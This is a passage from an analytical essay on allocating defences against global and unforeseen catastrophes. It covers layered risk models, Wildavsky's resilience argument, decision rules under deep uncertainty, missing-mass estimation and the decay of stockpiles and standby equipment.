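Here c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.2, then p is 0.01, or 1 per cent. Halving any one of the three would halve p to 0.5 per cent.

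Cutting c by five percentage points would halve the extinction risk, while the same cut to e would reduce it by a quarter and to g by only a tenth. Planners should therefore compare proportional reductions and ask how many times they could halve each factor with the resources they have.

A factor close to 1 is usually hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid impact causes a catastrophe, the damage will almost certainly be global, and people could do little to contain it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

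Each layer also becomes more expensive to improve once people have taken the cheap measures. Suppose the first halving of c costs 1 billion dollars in prevention, the first halving of g costs 3 billion in response, and the first halving of e costs 5 billion in resilience. Each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the one before. With 3 billion dollars, the best plan is to halve c twice and spend nothing on the other layers. With 21 billion, it is to halve c three times, g twice and e once, which reduces the extinction risk to one in 6,400. Spending the 21 billion on prevention alone would leave the risk at one in 1,600, because four halvings of c would cost 15 billion and a fifth would cost another 16 billion.

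These prices are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if costs rise in this way, a small budget may be best spent entirely on the cheapest layer, while a large one should fund all three.

### When nobody has conceived of the hazard

People can't design targeted prevention for a hazard they have never thought of. General safety norms may still lower c, especially for hazards that a small group creates by accident while doing something new. For example, trying every unfamiliar laboratory procedure on a small scale and behind barriers might prevent an accident of a kind nobody expected, but such norms wouldn't stop an unknown natural hazard.

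Once general norms have reduced the risk as far as they can, any further money has to go to response and resilience. If the example above had no prevention options, 21 billion dollars would pay for three halvings instead of six, and the extinction risk would be one in 800.

This reasoning shows where money can still be spent, but not that spending it there will do much good. For an unconceived hazard, g and e are as unknown as c. Suppose that unforeseen global catastrophes come in two equally common kinds. One kind leads to extinction 20 per cent of the time, and a food reserve would cut that to 10 per cent. The other always leads to extinction, with or without the reserve. The average value of e is then 0.6 without the reserve and 0.55 with it. The reserve lowers the extinction risk by only about 8 per cent because most of the risk comes from catastrophes it can't affect. A safety norm that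 halved the chance of each kind would reduce the risk six times as much.

Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, also doubts that unknown threats generally favour resilience. He argues that people usually know something about a threat, and that they need some information both to reduce its probability and to prepare to withstand it. During the Black Death, the Venetians had never heard of bacteria, but they knew something was spreading the disease and quarantined incoming ships. Baum thinks people could do little to become more resilient to a superintelligent AI or to extraterrestrials far more powerful than humans, so reducing the probability of these threats may work better. However, people have already thought of both threats and can try to prevent them.

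The layers can also fail together. The formula remains correct, because g and e are the probabilities that apply after the earlier layers have failed, but planners who estimate them from ordinary times will underestimate the risk. A major war might double all three factors in the original example, to 0.2, 1 and 0.4. The extinction risk would then rise from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, even if the war itself could not kill everyone.

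Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and illustrate them with the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra aircraft to Tenerife. The congestion forced planes to taxi along the runway, where two collided. Peace and international cooperation strengthen every layer, so promoting them is one of the few ways to reduce all three probabilities for a hazard nobody has thought of.

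Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A government too weak to inspect dangerous laboratories might also be too weak to distribute food, which would be a common-cause failure. Measures in one layer can also help or harm another. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left these interactions out of their model.

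### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Wildavsky thought resilience should be the default even for familiar technologies. Wildavsky (1979) made this argument in *Trial Without Error*, in a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He pointed out that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tried to guard against all of them would use up the resources it needed to deal with the one that happened. He would guard only against the most likely or most dangerous and deal with the others as they appeared. In energy policy, this meant using several sources of power so that no single failure could cut off the supply.

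A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner had described the choice as one between two errors. A society can err by omission, letting an avoidable disaster overwhelm it, or by exhaustion, using up its resources on disasters that never happen.

Wildavsky also believed that people become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. If people may try something new only with a guarantee against error, they don't find better ways of doing things, and existing dangers remain. Nichols and Wildavsky warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, as Sagan does, that extra safety devices can create new dangers. According to Short, Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" was that a system can adapt to new dangers only if its parts face risks. Wildavsky therefore warned against government rescues of large firms.

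His argument also relied on wealth, which he thought gave a society spare resources for any emergency. "Richer is safer", he wrote, as quoted by Hidden Cove. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks by about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The environmental magazine Grist reports that a person's chance of dying in a natural disaster was 6.5 times lower by the 2010s than in the 1980s, mainly because the world was better prepared. But some of that preparation depended on anticipation, since people built in concrete and steel because they expected floods. Their success against familiar hazards is weak evidence that they would cope with unfamiliar ones.

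Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge was missing, he thought anticipation might do more harm than good. People had both kinds in the campaign against smallpox, but they have neither for a hazard no one has thought of.

Short accepts much of this but thinks Wildavsky relied too heavily on trial and error. Public health monitoring has saved many lives, and it might not have existed if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wanted. The people who suffer from an error are also often not the people who gain from the trial. Short also warns that damage to the natural world might be approaching a point from which it cannot recover.

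### Errors that nobody survives

Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards* that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody could learn from an error that killed everyone. He concludes that people must foresee new types of threat and take decisive preventive action, even at a high moral and economic cost.

This objection rules out learning about extinction by experiencing it. But Wildavsky's strategy also included building up general resources, and a food store that people fill in advance can work the first time they need it. Bostrom's remedy, foresight, can't block a threat that remains unforeseen. His own list of ways humanity might end includes "something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that people have already imagined every significant risk.

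People can sometimes learn from a milder version of a disaster. Bostrom accepts that small meteor impacts help researchers estimate the probability of one large enough to wipe out humanity, but adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

The best reply to the objection is that people can first limit how bad an error could be, then learn by trial and error within that limit. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had handled five technological risks and found that trial and error works well if mistakes are bearable and people receive clear evidence of them fairly soon. Many environmental hazards don't meet at least one of these conditions. For example, persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate.

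Their best example of the alternative is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that it would create new epidemic diseases. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others, through physical barriers and the use of organisms that were unlikely to establish themselves outside the laboratory. Scientists then tested worst-case scenarios under controlled conditions. As the results and everyday experience proved reassuring, regulators gradually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

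Morone and Woodhouse consider this the easiest of their five cases, because scientists could contain and test the risks unusually well. Nobody could contain damage to the ozone layer, and companies had released the chemicals responsible for many years before anyone suspected harm. People normally contain a risk because they suspect something might go wrong. Starting every new activity on a small scale would give some protection even without that suspicion, but only if the harm became visible before the activity spread.

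### Taking more risks behind better defences

Better protection may encourage people to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. For example, a firm that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to be careful. The guards and engineers Sagan describes also took less care when they relied on a backup.

Suppose new shelters halve e in the original example from 0.2 to 0.1. If political leaders feel safer and take enough extra risks to double c, the extinction risk returns to 1 per cent. If c rises only from 0.1 to 0.15, the shelters still reduce the extinction risk, to 0.75 per cent, but they raise the chance of a global catastrophe that kills billions from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

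Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but it occurs only when someone can influence the hazard and expects to be safe from it. Shelters can't make asteroid impacts more common. People also can't knowingly take risks with a hazard they have never thought of, though they might become less careful with new technologies in general. The danger is greatest when a shelter protects only the leaders who could start a war. A reserve of plain food for the whole population would encourage those leaders much less, because their own lives after the war would still be terrible.

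### Defences that people need more often

Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of preparing for catastrophes, argues for spending more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience, because people need the earlier layers more often. In the original example, they would need the response layer one time in ten and the resilience layer one time in twenty. Grilo predicts that saving lives in smaller, more frequent catastrophes will usually do more good per dollar, even after allowing for effects on the distant future.

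Suppose a catastrophe kills 10 million people if it stays local, 4 billion if it becomes global, and all 8 billion if it causes extinction.

| Change to the original example | Extinction risk | Expected deaths, to the nearest 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 240 million |
| Halve c (prevention) | 0.5% | 120 million |
| Halve g (response) | 0.5% | 120 million |
| Halve e (resilience) | 0.5% | 220 million |

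All three changes reduce the extinction risk equally, but halving c or g prevents about six times as many expected deaths as halving e.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that his paper had considered only the risk of extinction. He agreed that society should lean towards response and especially prevention, because these also serve many of society's other aims. But he questioned Grilo's method, which values a life according to how far the population has fallen and does not analyse extinction directly. Grilo gives more weight to lives saved in worse catastrophes, and the result depends on how much more. People who care greatly about future generations have reason to choose a high weight and put more effort into resilience.

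Apart from general norms, people have few ways to prevent a hazard that nobody has thought of, so for such hazards Grilo's argument mostly favours response over resilience. The argument is much weaker against emergency food production than against shelters, because the last row of the table leaves out the lives that food would save in smaller famines.

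## Choosing defences without probabilities

The three-layer formula requires a probability for each layer, which nobody can supply for a hazard that no one has conceived of. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are doubtful or missing. These rules often lead to different choices, so the rule a government adopts partly determines which defences it chooses.

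### One table, several answers

Suppose a government can afford only one of three defences: a targeted shield against a hazard officials have listed, a threat-agnostic detection and response system, or a set of refuges. The table gives invented chances that humanity would survive a serious hazard of each kind.

| Hazard | Targeted shield | Detection and response | Refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 99% | 90% | 60% |
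| Unlisted and gradual | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Unlisted and sudden | 30% | 35% | 50% |

The expected value of a defence is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that the hazard is the listed one and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two, the shield's expected chance of survival is 0.8 × 99 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 86.2 per cent. The figure is 84.5 per cent for detection and 58.5 per cent for refuges.

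The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses no probabilities. Officials choose the defence whose worst result is best. In the worst case, the shield leaves a 30 per cent chance of survival, detection 35 per cent and refuges 50 per cent, so officials would build refuges.

Under minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, officials choose the defence whose largest possible regret is smallest. A defence's regret is the gap between its result and the best result that any available defence would have achieved against the same hazard. If an unlisted gradual hazard struck, the shield would give a 40 per cent chance and detection 90 per cent, so the shield's regret would be 50 points. The largest regret is 39 points for refuges and 15 for detection, so officials would choose detection.

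An older rule, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, gives every row the same probability when there is no reason to think any row more likely than another. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich treats it and maximin as the two classical rules for decisions under severe uncertainty. Laplace's rule also favours detection here.

| Rule | Shield | Detection | Refuges | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
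| Expected value, odds of 80, 10 and 10 | 86.2% | 84.5% | 58.5% | Shield |
| Equal odds | 56.3% | 71.7% | 55.0% | Detection |
| Maximin (worst result) | 30% | 35% | 50% | Refuges |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 50 points | 15 points | 39 points | Detection |

### Where the simple rules break down

Expected value is only as good as the odds. Let q be the chance that the hazard is unlisted, split equally between gradual and sudden. The expected chance of survival, in per cent, is then

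shield: 99 − 64q  detection: 90 − 27.5q  refuges: 60 − 7.5q

The shield is best when q is below about 25 per cent, and detection is best above that. Officials who estimate q at 20 per cent would therefore build a different defence from those who estimate it at 30, and neither group could show that the other was wrong.

Equal odds still have this problem because they depend on how officials divide up the possibilities. If officials split the sudden row into ten kinds of sudden hazard, each with the same survival chances as before, the table has 12 rows and sudden hazards receive ten twelfths of the probability. Refuges then offer the best chance of survival, at 51 per cent, compared with 44 for detection and 37 for the shield, even though the hazards themselves have not changed.

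Maximin ignores probability. Officials following it would choose refuges even if the chance of a sudden unlisted hazard were one in a million, although this would cut the chance of surviving the listed hazard from 99 per cent to 60. The rule also cannot rank the defences if one of the hazards considered would kill everyone whatever the defence, because every defence then has the same worst result, a zero chance of survival. Officials can break the tie by comparing the next-worst results, but this method also ignores probability.

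Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, because an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. Suppose an adviser proposes a new defence with a 90 per cent chance against sudden unlisted hazards but only 20 per cent against the other two kinds. Its regret could reach 79 points, so officials reject it. But including it in the comparison raises detection's largest regret from 15 points to 55, because detection does much worse than the new defence against a sudden hazard. The largest regret for refuges rises only to 40, so officials switch from detection to refuges.

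### Using a range of probabilities

A planner who can't defend a single probability may still be able to rule some out. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a consistent decision rule for such a person. They began with a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People can win 100 dollars by naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer urn A. No single probability fits these choices, because black and red would each need a chance below 50 per cent in urn B.

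In their theory a person considers a whole set of probability distributions, C, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over every P in C

Here f is an option, u measures how good an outcome is, and E_P is the expected value under the probabilities P. The person chooses the option with the highest V. This rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible distribution.

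Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy five conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name in urn B hedges against not knowing the contents, because it gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

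The rule is less cautious than maximin, but its result still depends on which probabilities are included in the set. Suppose officials agree only that q, the chance of an unlisted hazard, is between 10 and 40 per cent, and still split it equally between sudden and gradual hazards. The lowest expected values are then 79 per cent for detection, 73 per cent for the shield and 57 per cent for refuges, so they would choose detection. If they also don't know how to split q, the worst case is a 40 per cent chance of a sudden hazard and no chance of a gradual one. Detection then falls to 68 per cent and the shield to 71 per cent, so they would switch back to the shield.

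This sensitivity is the theory's main weakness for planning. The choice of defence depends on the limits of the set, which can be as hard to justify as a single probability. Nehring (2016) adds a related difficulty, that observers can't work out what people believe from their choices alone. A wide set might reflect real doubt about the odds or just a strong dislike of doubt.

### How wrong can the estimate be?

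Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for planners who have an estimate but don't know how far to trust it. They set a result they could accept and ask how wrong the estimate could be before a given plan failed to deliver it. The robustness of a plan d is

α̂(d) = the largest α for which r(d, u) ≤ r* for every u in U(α, û)

Here û is the estimate, u is the true value, and U(α, û) contains all values within distance α of the estimate. The loss from the plan is r, and r* is the largest loss the planners will accept.

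Suppose officials estimate that q is 20 per cent and want at least an 80 per cent chance of survival. The shield meets this standard until q reaches 29.7 per cent, so it can tolerate an error of 9.7 points. Detection can tolerate 16.4 points, and refuges fail even if the estimate is right. Officials would therefore choose detection. If they demanded 85 per cent instead, detection would fail even if the estimate were right, and the shield would tolerate an error of only 1.9 points. The method thus shows how much room for error officials give up when they demand a higher chance of survival.

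Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* sets out his argument that the robustness formula is a simple case of Wald's maximin, since planners look for the worst value at each distance from the estimate. His more damaging criticism is that the analysis is local, because planners start from an estimate they consider unreliable and stop at the nearest value that makes a plan fail. In an example in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), info-gap theory ranks a plan that fails over most of the possible range as more robust than one that meets the requirement over most of it, because the first works near the estimate and the second fails somewhere close to it.

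Sniedovich (2011) also quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who points out that the ranking can depend on how planners measure distance from the estimate. For instance, an error from 20 to 30 per cent is larger than one from 1 to 5 per cent in absolute terms, but much smaller in proportional terms.

Ben-Haim (2015) addresses both of Sniedovich's objections in a list of frequently asked questions about the theory. He usually argues that planners can let the range of error grow without limit, and that they need to know what result is good enough rather than how bad the worst case could be. Both points are fair, but values beyond the first failure still don't affect the ranking. The theory is therefore most useful when planners have some reason to trust their estimate, which they seldom have for unforeseen catastrophes.

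### Testing plans against thousands of futures

Robust Decision Making tests plans against a wide range of futures instead of starting from one estimate. It grew out of early 1990s work at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert and Popper recall that one of them was studying climate change and the other eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could help the military prepare for the next war instead of the last one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, presented the method as a way to choose present actions that serve long-term interests without predicting the future.

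Planners first agree on their goals, the actions available, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects them. They propose a plan, and the computer simulates it in thousands of futures that combine different values of the uncertain factors. A statistical search then identifies the conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails. The planners revise the plan to deal with these conditions, often by adding a measure that they will adopt only if a warning sign appears, and test it again. Finally, they compare what the remaining plans cost and where each is still weak. The aim is to choose a robust plan, one that performs acceptably across many futures rather than best in the most likely one.

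The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Lempert (2016) describes how the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method to study the river's supply and demand over the next 50 years. Planning from past records had become unreliable because river conditions seem to be moving away from those of the recent past (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

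The researchers simulated the existing system in about 24,000 futures that varied in river flow, demand and reservoir management. They found that Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, was in danger mainly when average flow was at or below its historical level and there was also a drought of several years. They then tested packages of measures that included saving water in cities and on farms, reusing waste water and removing salt from seawater. Some measures were useful in so many futures that the states could start with them and delay the expensive ones until the river showed signs of drying.

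The same approach can test the three defences against every possible set of odds for the rows of the table. If each set counts equally, detection has the highest expected value in about 80 per cent of them, and the shield and refuges in about 10 per cent each. Detection gives less than a 60 per cent chance of survival only when the chance of a sudden unlisted hazard is above 55 per cent. To address this weakness, officials might look for a plan that moves some of the money from detection to refuges.

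However, counting every set of odds equally assumes equal probabilities, as Laplace's rule does, but for sets of odds instead of outcomes. Calling a plan robust because it works in most of the simulated futures has the same problem, because the result depends on which futures someone chose to simulate and how many of each kind. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the conditions in which a plan fails instead of the number of futures. But if their model leaves out a hazard, none of the simulated futures will include it, even if they run 24,000.

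### When rows are missing

The table has two rows for unlisted hazards, but its numbers depend on officials knowing how such hazards behave. A real unlisted hazard might disable the detection equipment, or spread faster because people had gathered in refuges. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to reason under this kind of unawareness.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give the example of a moth that Australians released in the 1920s to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Someone who cared only about pests and weeds might have listed two possibilities, that the moth would eat the cactus or that it would not. That list omits the possibility that the moth would attack native plants and become a pest itself. The moth did destroy the cactus, but other imported species became pests. Steele and Stefánsson call discovering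 a possibility outside the old list an expansion of awareness, and dividing a listed possibility into more detailed ones a refinement.

One way to allow for the unknown is to add a catch-all row for everything else that might happen. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of a row that covers every other way the world might be, since the person lacks the concepts for some of them. They propose a more modest, subjective catch-all that stands for whatever the decision-maker suspects is missing. This row is no harder to understand than "some unusual road incident", which a commuter can take into account without imagining a flock of magpies attacking cyclists.

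They apply it to solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Suppose a policymaker thinks geoengineering would be worth 10 units more than doing nothing in every outcome she can describe, but sees a 5 per cent chance of an outcome she can't. The expected advantage of geoengineering is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05x, where x is its advantage in the catch-all row, and she should reject it if x is below −190. She can judge x partly from experience, since the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society. Experience seems a rough guide, but a better one than how much she likes surprises, which other writers think is almost all she has to go on.

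A catch-all row affects the ranking of options by expected value only if their outcomes would differ in it. Steele and Stefánsson observe that someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would kill everyone, because it would ruin every fund equally. A government choosing among defences likewise needs to know which would work better against the unknown, as well as how likely the unknown is. The general properties of a defence, such as whether one event could disable all of it, therefore matter more here than a precise probability for the catch-all.

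### Changing one's mind about what is possible

In standard Bayesian reasoning, people start with probabilities for a fixed list of possibilities and use evidence to rule some out. Growing awareness instead adds possibilities to the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could have considered reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a continent unknown to Europeans.

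They propose that a new possibility should take its probability proportionally from the old ones, so that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

P is a person's probability before the discovery, P⁺ is the probability after it, and A and B are two old possibilities that can't both be true. If officials gave three kinds of hazard probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, then discovered a fourth and gave it 20 per cent, the first three would fall to 64, 8 and 8 per cent. The rule provides no basis for giving the fourth 20 per cent instead of 2.

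Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea can itself be a reason to change the ratios. They imagine a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party, and he now thinks an affair much less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. He breaks the rule, but he isn't being irrational. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) also accepts that becoming aware of something can be informative in itself. The ratios should stay fixed only if the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare.

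The original theory also left out people who expect to discover something they can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) later added beliefs about the chance of such discoveries. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops the idea for someone who samples objects one at a time and may find a new kind.

Steele and Stefánsson's own rule, Awareness Reflection, is for people who expect their awareness to grow. It requires their present probability for an event to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose officials give unlisted hazards a 10 per cent chance, but think a planned study is equally likely to leave that figure alone or raise it to 30. They should already say 20 per cent. Otherwise they would accept bets now that they expect to regret once they know more, and a bookmaker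 could profit. The rule exempts people who expect something to impair their judgement in the meantime. A government whose past reviews have nearly always raised its estimate of danger could use the rule to allow for the next rise in advance. But the rule only makes present and expected probabilities agree, and both could still be wrong.

### Estimating the unseen from the seen

Past surprises can sometimes supply a number. While working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often something would appear that had not appeared before. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains that statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

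missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The idea becomes clearer if one takes each observation in turn and asks whether it would have been a surprise had it come last. Only kinds that appear once would have been. If 12 of 200 recorded accidents were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 6 per cent.

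The method works well when data are plentiful. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (National Academies, 2022), the proceedings of an American workshop, gives the example of a project in which Orlitsky and his students used the method to try to predict terrorist incidents in different types of cities.

There have been too few global catastrophes to estimate reliably the chance that the next one will have a new cause. The Good–Turing method estimates this chance as the share of past events whose cause has appeared only once. Among the suspected causes of the five great mass extinctions, warming and cooling each appear twice and an asteroid impact once, so the estimate is one in five, or 20 per cent. If researchers classified the events more finely and found a different cause for each, the estimate would be 100 per cent. If they grouped the warming, the cooling and the impact together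 as "sudden changes of climate", it would be zero.

Even with agreed categories, the error would be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations, which implies a typical error of about 35 percentage points with five observations and 2.5 points with a thousand. A sample without any one-off events can be especially misleading, because the estimate is then zero. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) notes that the range of uncertainty around it also shrinks to zero, which wrongly suggests that the sample has ruled out surprises.

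The estimate also assumes that observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. People now create hazards that did not exist a century ago, so even a perfect record of the past could produce a wrong estimate. The missing mass measures only how often something new will occur, not how many people it will kill.

### Toby Ord's one in thirty

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless estimates a chance of about 1 in 30 that an unforeseen danger of human making will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 50 for a group of other foreseen dangers from human activity that includes nanotechnology and lasting tyranny, and 1 in 6 for all risks combined.

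The estimate rests on Ord's judgement, not on a model or a count of past events. His main argument is that if scientists in 1930 had listed the threats to humanity over the next hundred years, they would have missed most of those that now cause concern, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* also argues that an unknown mechanism might be easier to trigger than any known one, and that growing technological power could keep creating more such mechanisms. History makes it likely that people will discover new dangers, but it gives much less support for a figure of 1 in 30, because none of the dangers that scientists would have missed in 1930 has destroyed humanity.

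Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this margin surprisingly narrow and suggests that it may be reasonable to be unsure of the estimates' order of magnitude.

A threefold error in Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers could change the choice of defence. These dangers make up a fifth of his total risk, just below the 25 per cent at which detection overtakes the shield in the table. With the other risks unchanged, their share would be 43 per cent if the figure were three times higher and 8 per cent if it were three times lower. The comparison is loose, because Ord estimates how often hazards will end in catastrophe, while the table uses the odds of each kind of hazard striking. However, an estimate of those odds would be no more certain than Ord's.

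### Does every choice imply a probability?

Many Bayesians think that the search for rules without probabilities is a mistake, because officials have to choose something and their choice implies certain odds. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. If officials want the best chance of survival and choose detection over the shield, they are acting as if unlisted hazards had more than about a 25 per cent chance. Bayesians say officials should state this number so that others can question it.

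People who refuse to settle on a single probability can also miss a certain profit. Suppose someone believes only that between 40 and 60 per cent of the balls in Ellsberg's urn B are black, and follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A bet that pays 100 dollars on either colour is then worth 40 dollars to her. If a dealer offers each bet separately for 45 dollars, she turns down both, although together they would cost 90 dollars and pay 100 for certain. Anyone with a single probability would have taken at least one, because the chances of black and red must add up to 100 per cent. She can avoid this mistake by considering the two bets together, but she may not know when offered the first that the second is coming.

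*Unawareness as a computational constraint* extends the Bayesian case to possibilities a person has not thought of. It treats unawareness as a limit on how much a person can compute, so the uncertainty that remains is the ordinary kind, which precise probabilities can describe. This explains well how an official short of time overlooks a familiar hazard, but it is less convincing for the builders of the Via Cassia, who could have thought for years without arriving at the concept of eutrophication.

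The best answer to the Bayesians is that a choice implies much less than a full set of probabilities. If gradual and sudden hazards are equally likely, choosing detection is compatible with any chance of an unlisted hazard from 25 to 100 per cent. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only for people who meet his conditions over a vast range of choices, including imaginary ones, and people who prefer urn A for both colours don't meet them. A probability worked out from a decision also can't justify that decision, because the officials would have to choose a defence before they could learn which odds supported it.

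Officials can still use the Bayesian point to check their choice. Refuges have the highest expected value in the table only if the chance of a sudden unlisted hazard is at least two in three, however likely the other kinds are. Few people would defend a figure that high, so officials who chose refuges as their only defence would need a reason other than the average chance of survival. The choice between the shield and detection is closer, because Ord's margin of error alone allows the share of unforeseen dangers to be above or below 25 per cent.

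## How unused defences decay

People who choose a defence assume it will still work when the hazard arrives, which could be decades later. In the meantime, machines rust and governments spend the money on other things. A refuge built to keep people alive after a global catastrophe might have to stay usable for centuries before anyone needs it.

### Faults that nobody notices

Hospital staff who use a machine every day soon notice when it breaks. A standby generator can break silently, and they find out only at the next test or in the next power cut. Engineers often assume that such a machine has a constant failure rate, λ. If it worked at the last test, the chance that it is broken t years later is

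1 − e^(−λt)

which is close to λt while λt is small. The chance therefore rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, T years later. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the average over the whole interval:

average chance of being broken ≈ λT / 2

If the generator has a failure rate of 2 per cent a year and is tested every year, it is broken about 1 per cent of the time. The table gives exact figures for longer gaps between tests, for which the approximation overstates how often the generator is broken.

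| Years between tests | Average chance of being broken | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 50 | 37% | 63% |
| 100 | 57% | 86% |

Testing also does some harm. It puts the machine out of service for a while and wears it down, and staff may reconnect it wrongly or leave a tool inside. Golay considers human error typically the most important of these problems. If d is the average time out of service per test, including repairs, and λ is the failure rate, the best interval between tests is √(2d/λ). For a generator that fails at 2 per cent a year and is out of service for one day per test, that is about six months.

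A test also reveals only the faults it is designed to detect. In one of Golay's examples, a device is unavailable about 7 per cent of the time, or almost 9 per cent after allowing for a 2 per cent chance of a defect that the tests never check. An engineer can run a shelter's ventilation every year and still not know whether 150 people could live there together.

Two generators are less likely to be broken at the same time if their owners test them on different dates. If each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year and staff test both on the same day each year, both are broken about 1/7,500 of the time. Testing them six months apart cuts this to about 1/12,000. It also makes a crew less likely to repeat a mistake on both, as mechanics did when they left the oil seals off all three engines of the Lockheed airliner.

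The failure rate is hard to learn from a single machine. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a component that is tested yearly and fails about once in 56 years. An installation with 25 of them can expect a failed test about every second year, but someone responsible for only one could test it every year of their career and never see it fail.

Stockpiled masks, medicines and food have a shelf life. If a government buys its whole stock in one year, all of it expires at about the same time, which is a predictable common-cause failure. Buying a fifth of the stock every year spreads the losses over time, but only if the funding continues.

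### A cost that people see every year

Suppose a reserve costs 2 million dollars a year and would prevent 1 billion dollars of damage in a disaster that happens once a century. On average it saves 10 million dollars a year, five times what it costs. But a politician who pays for it during a four-year term has only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it used, and if it isn't used, it looks like waste.

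*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with disaster spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

California's mobile hospitals are an example of this decay. In 2006, amid fears of bird flu, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. They were part of a larger reserve that UCSF (2012) valued at $139.2 million. According to an investigation quoted by CalMatters, the reserve included 50 million N95 respirators, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds.

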